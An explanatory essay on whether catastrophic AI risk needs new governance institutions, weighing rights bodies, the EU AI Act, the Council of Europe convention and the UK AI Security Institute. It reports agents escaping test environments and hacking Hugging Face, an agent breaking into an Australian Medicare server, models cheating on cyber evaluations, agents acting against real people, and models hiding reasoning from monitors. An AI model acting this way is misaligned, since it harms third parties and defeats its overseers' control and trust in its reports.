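# The argument that catastrophic AI risks need purpose-built governance institutions

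## The claim in dispute and the bodies it concerns

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and institutions that governments and companies use to steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. People in the field disagree about who should handle the worst risks. Some writers hold that the bodies already policing AI for discrimination and privacy violations cannot cope with dangers on the scale of mass death, and that governments should found new institutions to do so. Others would give existing bodies more to do, or think existing law already covers most of what is needed. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That same month, leaders of more than 20 countries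 raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

### Two kinds of institution

Rights and fairness bodies are institutions meant to protect people from discrimination, privacy violations and other breaches of rights. An equality body might take up the case of a job applicant whom a hiring algorithm screened out because of their ethnicity. A data protection authority might act against a company that feeds patients' records into a model without a legal basis. Human rights courts also belong to this group.

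A purpose-built institution is a national or international body set up specifically to deal with catastrophic or frontier AI risk. A clear example is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to an article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, the institute grew out of British policymakers' concern about large-scale harms such as cyberattacks. Governments that expect labour disruption rather than catastrophe put their institutional effort elsewhere, according to the same article.

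The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI fits the definition only in part. The panel is new and AI is its only subject, but its members study AI as a whole, with catastrophe as one topic among several. The UN picked the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve independently of any government or company. IT-Online, a technology news site, reported that the panel's co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

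Catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or worse. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as AI improves. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. It need not be catastrophic. The Center on International Cooperation, drawing on the UN panel's work, recounts an episode in July 2026 in which a swarm of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by the company OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. That comes close to loss of control on a small scale. The word "lasting" in the definition of catastrophic risk separates such episodes from a permanent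 loss of control.

### Where the dispute came from

Three papers published between 2018 and 2020 were attempts to reconcile two groups of AI researchers. One group studied harms that AI was already causing, such as racial bias in the software that US courts used to assess offenders. The other studied what far more advanced systems might do. Relations were poor. Among prominent AI researchers, Kate Crawford had called worry about an AI apocalypse a distraction from real problems, and Andrew Ng had compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

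Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two groups presentists and futurists. He argued that the division that mattered was instead between people who pursue AI for its intellectual interest and people who pursue it for its effects on society. In his view, presentists and futurists who cared about society could work together on professional norms, on technical research that would make any AI safer, and on policy.

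Baum mentioned institutions only briefly, in his discussion of policy. He gave two reasons why policy on present AI helps with future AI. First, making such policy builds processes and skills, as legal scholars learn how the technology works and governments gain a reason to hire people who know AI. Second, some measures stay useful as the technology changes, and he included policies that "establish institutions for AI governance" among them. He did not specify which institutions, so a reader could take the remark as support for either an equality body with an AI department or an entirely new agency.

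Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the split between the camps a mistake. They argued that people who care about the long term should attend to the short term, because research directions, policies and collaborations that take shape now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. People who care about present harms could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency work. Their abstract is no more specific about institutions than "policies, and collaborations".

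With Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, the target became the distinction itself. They argued that "near-term" and "long-term" run together four separate matters:

- capabilities: whether the concern is today's AI systems or much more advanced ones
- impacts: whether the effects come soon or far in the future
- certainty: how well anyone understands the problem
- extremity: how large the harm could be

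Each dimension is a matter of degree, and an issue can be near-term on one and long-term on another. An algorithm in use today, for example, might entrench an injustice so deeply that inequality becomes irreversible, so a near-term capability would have a long-term impact. Confusing the dimensions also led people to argue past one another. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni attacked the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI with survey evidence that experts did not expect it soon, although Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone advised researchers to specify which dimension they mean, state their assumptions, and find out why others have different priorities, but proposed no governance institutions.

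Work of this sort suggests that governance built now for present harms will also shape long-term outcomes, though none of the three papers puts it quite so broadly. A later paper, *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), gives the clearest version. It describes path dependence (early choices narrow later ones), lock-in (some choices become too hard to reverse), and present problems that leave a society more exposed to later dangers. As a remedy, it proposes an "incompletely theorized agreement", a notion from legal theory in which people settle on a measure while still disagreeing about why it is right. An essay from Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, gives the example of algorithmic bias, which could entrench discrimination and lock in inequality.

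The claim that present governance will *shape* long-term outcomes is easily confused with the stronger claim that it will *suffice*. Present governance shapes those outcomes if what data protection authorities do about AI this year matters later. It suffices only if those authorities, or something that grows out of them, can handle a catastrophic risk when it arrives. The bridging papers support the weaker claim, which people who want new institutions can accept while denying the stronger one. They can even use path dependence in their own argument, since if early arrangements stick, leaving catastrophic risk with the wrong bodies now will be hard to undo.

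The dispute continued despite efforts to reconcile the two sides. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) found that researchers and regulators were still struggling to attend to both kinds of risk at once, and warned that both might go without proper management.

### The argument for a purpose-built institution

One more term comes first. An institution's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that its founding law or treaty gives it. With that in hand, the case for new institutions runs as follows:

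1. Catastrophic AI risks differ in kind from the harms that rights and fairness bodies handle.
2. Rights and fairness bodies lack the mandate to deal with catastrophic risks.
3. They lack the expertise.
4. They lack the speed.
5. Extending them would not close the gap.
6. A purpose-built institution would do better.

Therefore governments should build one.

This chain is reconstructed from the work of authors with different concerns. None of them asserts all of it, and several were writing about related subjects, such as US federal agencies or governance in general.

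**Difference in kind.** Prunkl and Whittlestone do not assert this premise, but their dimensions help to state it, since a biased hiring tool and a permanent loss of control lie far apart on extremity and certainty. *AI Governance* (2026), a paper from the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, goes further. It argues that rapid growth in capability, uses in nearly every field and almost free copying together make AI a poor fit for templates designed for other dangerous technologies. Because the paper compares AI with those technologies and not with discrimination, its argument also counts against copying a nuclear agency. France gave a security version of the premise in September 2026, when it convened the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes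 dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring the matter under the Council's authority. That would put catastrophic risk outside the usual work of an equality body, but it would assign the risk to an institution that has existed since 1945.

On mandate, the closest support comes from a memo by LawAI, a think tank on law and AI. LawAI asked whether the US government could use its existing legal powers to oversee AI hardware and the creation and spread of AI systems. Its short answer was "no", and it added that something as large as a licensing regime should not normally come from the executive without Congress. The memo covers federal powers, not those of rights bodies. One might infer that a body with a narrower remit would fall further short, but LawAI does not.

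**Expertise.** According to *AI Governance*, the analytical foundations for rigorous thought about the subject do not yet exist, and different communities use "AI safety" in at least four senses. Baum had earlier observed that well-paid private jobs make it hard for governments to attract AI experts. Both points also apply to bodies that do not deal with rights and fairness.

The premise about **speed** has the most public support, again mostly in a general form. Harris begins *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, by stating that AI development has outpaced governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a summit in Barbados in November 2026 that the ability to govern AI must develop as quickly as AI does, and asked for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by the following year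 (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

**Extension.** The opposition on this point is well organised. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and placed them among five broad approaches to international governance. Advocates of one approach would apply existing international law, including human rights law, because they think it already covers AI. Advocates of another would adapt existing organisations. Both groups in effect reject premise 5. They would build on a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one issue with none of them in charge. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, found that existing bodies perform only a few of the functions that advanced AI may require, but left open whether existing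 or new bodies should perform the rest.

**A better institution.** Maas and Villalobos come nearest to stating the premise that a new institution would govern advanced AI better. They wrote that because the technology is new, technically unusual and high in stakes, new institutions "might be better positioned" to deal with it. They also cautioned that founding one is not necessarily easy and that recent trends push states towards extending the institutions they have. Harris wants an interim international institution. *AI Governance* proposes something more modest, an independent research institution with a long time horizon, with the RAND Corporation's work on nuclear strategy as the precedent. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) also argue from precedent, saying that the world has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now govern AI.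 Robinson is a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, which suggests that the dispute is not simply between people concerned with rights and people concerned with catastrophe.

Some recent appeals come close to endorsing purpose-built institutions but stop short of it. The open letter in the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026) asks for a special session on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities, but a session is a meeting rather than an institution. Participants in the Barbados summit wanted "stronger institutions", particularly in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), which could mean strengthening existing ones. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch Ministry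 of Foreign Affairs, governments agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is a reason not to rely on any single body, even a new one. The US government opposes purpose-built international institutions outright. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

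The meaning of "do better" depends on the institution's design. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities, and an AI agency modelled on it would specialise in verification, which means checking, by inspection or technical means, that a state or company does what it has promised. CERN is the European laboratory where countries share the cost of particle physics. An AI counterpart would pool compute, the specialised chips and processing power needed to train and run AI models. A panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) would assess the scientific evidence and leave decisions to governments.

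Any of these bodies would also need legitimacy. An institution has legitimacy in the normative sense if it has the right to set rules, and in the sociological sense if those affected believe it has that right. It can have either kind without the other. A new body has no record, so its founders may look for inherited legitimacy, which it gains from an older institution that founds it, hosts it or supplies its norms.

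### How the premises depend on one another

The argument's conclusion can still follow if one of its premises is false. A serious enough lack of mandate, expertise or speed would by itself make rights and fairness bodies unfit for the task. Even if data protection authorities acted very quickly, for example, they might have no power to stop a company from training a dangerous model. The argument does not strictly need the premise that catastrophic risks differ in kind from familiar harms either, because a body can lack the powers to deal with a familiar harm.

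Nothing else in the argument can replace premise 5 or 6 if either is false. If a change in the law could give an existing body everything it lacks, the case for a new one fails, however poor the existing body is today. If a new institution would be just as slow and short of experts, there is little reason to found it.

Premise 5 must also establish more than its wording suggests. The complaints about mandate, expertise and speed concern rights and fairness bodies, which are a small part of the existing institutions. A government that accepted all these complaints could still turn to the Security Council, a nuclear regulator or a product safety agency. To reach the conclusion, a defender must show that founding a new body would work better than extending any existing body or combination of bodies.

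The conclusion has a national and an international version. Britain has already acted on the national one with its AI Security Institute. An international institution needs agreement among states that compete over the technology, and even if a national institute works well, that does not show that those states can agree.

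## Whether rights and fairness bodies have the mandate

### How a rights body comes to act

When a job applicant rejected by a hiring algorithm goes to an equality body, her case usually has four steps. She shows that the rejection affected her personally, and she makes a complaint. The body then checks whether the employer broke an existing rule, here the ban on discrimination. If so, she gets a remedy, perhaps compensation or an order that the employer stop using the software. Human rights courts follow much the same steps. The European Court of Human Rights accepts individual applications only from people or groups who claim to be victims of a breach, and normally only after they have tried their national courts.

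Suppose a company is training a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, or that its developers might be unable to control. There is no particular victim, because the danger falls on everyone more or less equally. Nobody complains, because few people outside the company know what the model can do. There may be no rule to judge the training run by, since no earlier case has settled how dangerous a model is allowed to be. A remedy after the event would be useless, because no court can compensate the dead or restore control that people have lost for good.

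This argument for premise 2 fairly describes what these bodies ordinarily do, but the law allows them to do more. Data protection authorities in the EU can open an inquiry without a complaint, and companies must assess some risky uses of personal data before they start. Human rights courts can also act before harm occurs. In *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain would breach the ban on inhuman treatment if it extradited Jens Soering, a murder suspect, to Virginia, where he risked years on death row. The harm had not yet happened, but the judges knew exactly whose rights were at stake. This suggests that a rights court can act without a past harm more easily than it can act without an identifiable victim.

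### Rights law on distant and diffuse harm

The right to life is a rights body's most promising basis for addressing catastrophic risk. It gives states positive duties to protect people, as well as a duty not to kill them. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, set these out in General Comment 36 (2018). States must take reasonable care to protect people from private parties, and must address threats to life that they can reasonably foresee. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The Committee applied this reasoning to climate change and to weapons of mass destruction, which states must act to stop from spreading. It also opposed developing autonomous weapons unless their use would respect the right to life.

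On this reading, a government would already be breaching human rights law if it ignored good evidence that a company's model could help kill thousands of people. This is a serious objection to premise 2, because it means human rights law covers catastrophic AI risk without a new treaty.

The Committee's own powers are more limited. Its general comments are influential interpretations of the covenant, but they do not bind states as the covenant does. It hears individual complaints only from people who claim to be victims, and only against states that have accepted the complaints procedure. The United States has not accepted it and China has not ratified the covenant, so the procedure does not cover the two countries with the most advanced AI developers. To protect life from dangerous models, a state also needs somebody to test them and somebody with the power to stop them. The right to life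 may therefore oblige a government to create the institution that the argument calls for.

The European Court of Human Rights went further than the Committee in a climate case, *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four individual women complained that weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The court found a breach of the right to private and family life by sixteen votes to one. Switzerland had not worked out a carbon budget or any equivalent limit on national emissions, and it had missed its own past targets. The court held Switzerland responsible even though many countries contribute to warming and much of the damage lies in the future.

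The court was stricter about who counts as a victim. It rejected the four women's complaints because an individual in a climate case must face unusually intense exposure to harm and have a pressing need for protection, but it accepted the association's complaint. A group formed to protect people from AI catastrophe might hope for the same treatment, though the court tied its new rule on associations to the particular features of climate change and still refused to hear complaints on behalf of the general public.

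Such a group would also have trouble at the third step, the comparison with a rule. The Strasbourg judges could rely on decades of IPCC assessments, the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement and Switzerland's own climate law. Frontier AI has no equivalent of a carbon budget, so a court would have little to measure a government's conduct against. Even in the climate case, the judges left the choice of measures to Switzerland, and in June 2024 both chambers of its parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

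So premise 2 is too strong if it means that rights bodies have no authority over a diffuse, long-term danger. A rights court can rule that a government must have a policy on such a danger, but it is not the court's job to write the policy or to send someone into a data centre to check that it is being followed.

### The Council of Europe's convention

General Comment 36 and the climate judgment both extend older texts, but a newer treaty deals with AI directly. The Council of Europe (2024), the human rights organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can also join.

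Part of the convention follows the four steps. People whose rights an AI system has affected must be able to complain to an authority, and they must get enough information to contest a decision. But Article 16 also covers harm that has not happened yet. Governments that join must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, taking into account how severe and probable the harm is. Where appropriate, the measures must require testing before anyone first uses a system. Governments must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. These requirements are close to what people who worry about catastrophe ask for. The difference is that the convention frames every risk as a risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, though a mass-casualty attack or a lasting loss of human control would plainly threaten all three.

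Article 3 limits the convention's scope. It excludes national defence entirely. A government also need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. This exemption covers what a state does to protect itself, not every AI risk that threatens national security. A commercial chatbot that could help a terrorist therefore remains within the convention, though the same model may fall outside it once an intelligence service adopts it.

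The convention lets governments either apply its principles to private developers or address the risks by "other appropriate measures", and they must declare which. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* connects this handling of public authorities and private companies to the treaty's negotiation within the Council of Europe.

For frontier AI, the exemption for research may matter more than the one for defence. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, and a developer could lose control of a model before releasing it. The exemption does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lawyer might argue that this includes any test of a model capable of breaking out of its test environment, but a government that did not want to regulate its laboratories could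 read it more narrowly. Governments must also exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks arising in research, which at least gives them a reason to ask about those risks.

The convention lets each government choose who oversees compliance. Each must "establish or designate" an independent body with enough powers, expertise and resources for the task, which could be its data protection authority or a new agency. The only international body is a conference of the member governments, which discusses problems, makes recommendations and receives periodic reports but has no inspectors.

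### Two sets of powers in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024, a regulation that binds companies directly, gives rights authorities and the EU's AI Office very different powers. Amendments changed some of these powers on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent guide to the Act. The new wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

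Article 77 of the Act gives national authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, a right to information about AI systems used for the high-risk purposes listed in an annex, such as hiring and policing. An authority can obtain the documentation that companies must keep on such a system if it needs the documents to do its job. If the documents are not enough to determine whether someone broke rights law, the authority can ask for a technical test of the system.

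Since July 2026 these requests go through the market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police AI products. They must hand over the material without undue delay. The amending regulation, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, lets rights authorities keep any powers other laws give them to question companies directly. Mondaq reported that EU data protection authorities, in an opinion on the proposed change, supported closer cooperation but asked for a clearer division of roles.

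None of this gives an equality body power over a general-purpose model itself. That power belongs exclusively to the European Commission, which must entrust the work to its AI Office. The office can demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary. It can do so specifically to investigate systemic risks, which the 2024 Act defines by the capabilities of the most powerful models and their possible effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to risks, and the office can act without a victim or a complaint.

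The contrast supports premise 2. European legislators had equality bodies and data protection authorities available in every member state, but they gave the power to recall a dangerous model to the Commission instead. The Commission, however, is almost as old as European integration. The AI Office is legally one of its functions, and the Act treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. This complicates citing the AI Office as a purpose-built institution.

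The Act does not support premise 1. It defines all risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a biased hiring tool and a model that helps make weapons differ by degree. Its definition of a serious incident lists a breach of fundamental-rights law alongside a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. If a company builds a hiring tool on its own model, a complaint about discrimination may now reach the same office that watches for systemic risk.

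The Act also has gaps that no division of labour among its authorities can fill. It does not cover AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. These exclusions are similar to those in the Council of Europe's convention, and they limit the AI Office as much as any equality body.

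### Britain's change of remit

Britain separated the two mandates more openly than the EU did. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), said the institute would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and the institute would assess frontier AI with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

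The items on the list all concern crime or national security, but they are not all catastrophic risks. Fraud and child sexual abuse happen now, to people the police can identify, and the criminal laws against them long predate AI. The list therefore does not show official endorsement of premise 1, since it does not separate catastrophic risks from ordinary harms. Bias and free speech are rights questions, and in Britain bodies such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission already deal with bias. Loss of control remained a stated concern. Ten days after the announcement, a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes British parliamentary records, repeated a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

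The institute's mandate also limits what it can do, even though it covers the right topic. Its task is to build scientific evidence for policymakers, and the announcement gave it no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

People concerned with present harms saw the announcement as a warning that a separate mandate for catastrophic risk lets a government stop working on discrimination and surveillance while still appearing to take AI seriously. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, was "deeply concerned" by the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025). The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, was worried about the new defence partnership. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute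 Transition* (2025) warned that using frontier models for national security carries serious risks of its own, including the models' vulnerability to cyberattack.

It is hard to tell how much Britain gave up. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, described security as its focus from the start. If they were right, the institute had been doing little work on bias anyway. Even then, the announcement closed off the possibility that the government's best-known AI body might one day take on bias.

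The EU's amendments put off the duties for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months while the AI Office gained powers. This was not a second example of moving resources from discrimination to catastrophe, because the legislators' stated aim was to lighten the burden on business, and the AI Office's new powers can also help with complaints about discrimination. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis from a European network of digital rights groups, called the package a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". The independent guide to the Act points out that nothing already in force was lost and that the amendments added two new bans. Both descriptions are accurate, since the delayed duties had not yet begun. The delay does hurt rights authorities especially, because much of the paperwork they are entitled to see will not exist until companies have to produce it.

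The British case shows that a separate mandate can neglect present harms, since a minister needed only a press release to bring this about, but neither case shows that it must. A founder could guard against this by writing a statute that requires the new body to refer rights problems to the equality regulator, or by making sure that the regulator has the means to take them up.

### Whether catastrophe is a different kind of harm

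Both the British remit and the worry about it assume that present harms and catastrophe are separate and compete for attention. Kasirzadeh (2024) rejects this assumption in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Existential risk, the extreme end of catastrophic risk, means human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two causal routes to it. On the decisive route, a single superintelligent system with the wrong goal rapidly takes over the resources it needs and leaves people no chance to correct it. On the accumulative route, many smaller harms wear down institutions and economies until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

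A thought experiment set in 2040 illustrates the second route. AI-made propaganda and fake videos have ruined public debate. Criminals use poorly secured household devices to attack power and communication networks, and private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Societies might survive any one of these problems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe any source of news turn on one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

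If this is how a catastrophe could happen, premise 1 is false for a large class of catastrophic risks. A data protection authority that stopped mass surveillance in 2030 would be preventing a catastrophe, even if its founding law did not mention catastrophes.

The story shows that such a route is conceivable, but not how likely it is, and Kasirzadeh asks for simulations to test and refine the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, arguing that today's world is far more tightly connected and that COVID-19 spread from one region into a global emergency. But the world recovered from COVID-19, so although the pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, it is rather poor evidence that they are irreversible.

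Kasirzadeh does not conclude that existing bodies are enough. Kasirzadeh argues that decisive risks call for central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI and the ability to respond quickly. The proposal for accumulative risks is a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. The two approaches would be combined and build on existing structures. This is meant to address the "risk fragmentation problem", Kasirzadeh's term for the way dangers can build up in the gaps between frameworks that each cover one type of risk. For example, an equality body examines one biased tool and a privacy regulator examines one leak, but neither is responsible for assessing their combined effect.

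The accumulative view therefore weakens premise 1 but leaves much of premise 2 intact. It also supports premise 2 in a new way, because a mandate over individual breaches does not include their combined effect. Defenders of the argument would do better to drop the claim that catastrophic harms are a separate kind and base their case on the task of preventing them. Someone has to act without representing any particular person, before any rule has been broken, and often on information that only a company holds. Equality bodies were not set up to do this, even if the progression from bias to catastrophe is gradual.

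### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. The incident was small and nobody died. It is a hard case for premise 2 because the government was a victim of sorts and breaking into computers was already a crime, yet the government did not learn of the break-in for almost twelve weeks.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had set an internal agent to research medical spending without the usual safeguards of its public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server run its commands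 without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address the public uses to report security flaws. Staff found the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

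| Body | Ground on which it could act | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy regulator | Unauthorised access to personal information | The whole incident, if the agent reached no personal information |
| Human rights or equality commission | A complaint from someone whose rights suffered | The whole incident, since no such person has come forward |
| Police and prosecutors | Unauthorised access to a computer | Possibly any offence, if nobody intended the break-in |
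| Cybersecurity agencies | Protection of government systems | How OpenAI trained and supervised the agent |
| AI Safety Institute | Its general task of studying AI risks | Anything that companies do not report to it |
| A body with the EU AI Office's powers | Systemic risk from a general-purpose model | Possibly the agent itself, if OpenAI was still testing an unreleased model |

Among the rights bodies, the privacy regulator comes closest to having the mandate, but its power to act depends on whether personal information was involved. Privacy law would have applied if the agent had opened a single patient's file, though the agent's conduct would have been just as worrying without that. Even then, Australia's data breach rules put the duty to notify people on the organisation that held the data, and Services Australia could not report a breach it did not know about.

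Criminal law has a different difficulty. The government's inquiry was to examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). But hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI maintains that the break-in was unintentional. Officials are therefore considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would make a company liable for not stopping the harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). It would not require anyone to have intended the agent to break in, but it would still apply only after the event.

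The last row of the table is a problem for advocates of a purpose-built institution. If the same thing had happened in Europe, the AI Office might have found that an internal agent on an evaluation or training run fell under the Act's exemption for research and testing. The Office could argue that an agent loose on the live internet is being tested in real-world conditions, which the exemption does not cover. The Council of Europe's convention allows a similar argument, since a test that reaches a national health portal could well interfere with someone's rights. Neither argument is certain to succeed.

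Australia's government treated the Medicare portal breach as a security issue. According to Bot Mutiny, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran a rapid review with the cybersecurity agencies, the AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI and Services Australia; no privacy or human rights body was among them. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (2026) that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and set out new internal controls.

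In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to "consider" mandatory reporting, within set time limits, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. This is weaker than the compulsory reporting described in the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. The government also plans a dedicated AI regulator that can impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and legislation is due in 2027.

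The reporting duty addresses what went wrong more directly than the other plan does. Australia already had an AI Safety Institute in September 2026, and it heard about the breach no sooner than the prime minister's office did. Parliament could require companies to report such incidents to the privacy regulator, the national cybersecurity coordinator or the new regulator. Under such a law, any of the three would have known about the breach far earlier. None of them could have demanded a report in June, because no law required OpenAI to make one.

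## Whether rights and fairness bodies have the expertise

If OpenAI had reported the Medicare break-in the day after it happened, the body receiving the report would have had to read the agent's logs, work out why an assignment about medical spending ended in an attack on a server, and judge whether other agents were likely to do the same. Premise 3 is that an equality body or a data protection authority could not do this.

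Testing frontier models requires skilled staff, access to unreleased models, enough compute to run the tests, and clearance to handle biological, chemical and cyber information that is too dangerous to publish. Hiring can solve a shortage of staff, but access depends on a company's consent or a legal power, and clearance depends on the security services.

### What one evaluation took

Companies often use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor checks an agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, for signs that something is wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how well this works, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports discouraging results. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at keeping something out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to.

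*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties its team of eight had tracked from model to model since May were weakening faster than expected. A consultant on a single contract would have had no earlier results for comparison. Staff must also know how tests go wrong. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a tester who missed the cheating could have mistaken it for skill.

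The institute tested models before their release. In at least one case it had a version with the safeguards switched off, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Companies do not sell such versions to the public. They are useful for testing because when a model refuses a dangerous task, the tester learns little about whether the model could have done it.

Apollo Research, which investigates whether models work against their developers, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that even a test shortly before release can come too late. It points out that the behaviour behind July's Hugging Face hack arose much earlier in development, so nobody could have caught it by testing the finished model. AISI has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. An equality body could ask for the same arrangement,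 but it is hard to see why a company would hand an unreleased model to people who could not test it.

Compute affects a test's result as well as its cost. AISI found that raising the usual limits on an agent's compute in tests changed both the agent's measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. An evaluator with a small budget may therefore stop a test too early and wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

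Much of the institute's other work comes closer to relying on secrets about pathogens than the monitoring study, which did not need them. Its researchers have studied more than 30 frontier systems, in fields including chemistry and biology, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. To judge whether a model's advice on making a pathogen would work, someone on the team has to know the correct method, and few governments would share that with an office that handles discrimination complaints.

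The tests can also do harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted the agents' internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. Most testing resumed around the end of September, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. The episode supports premise 3, since a data protection authority would have been even less ready for it. It also counts against premise 6, because even a well-funded specialist body did not have adequate safeguards.

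### Budgets and staff

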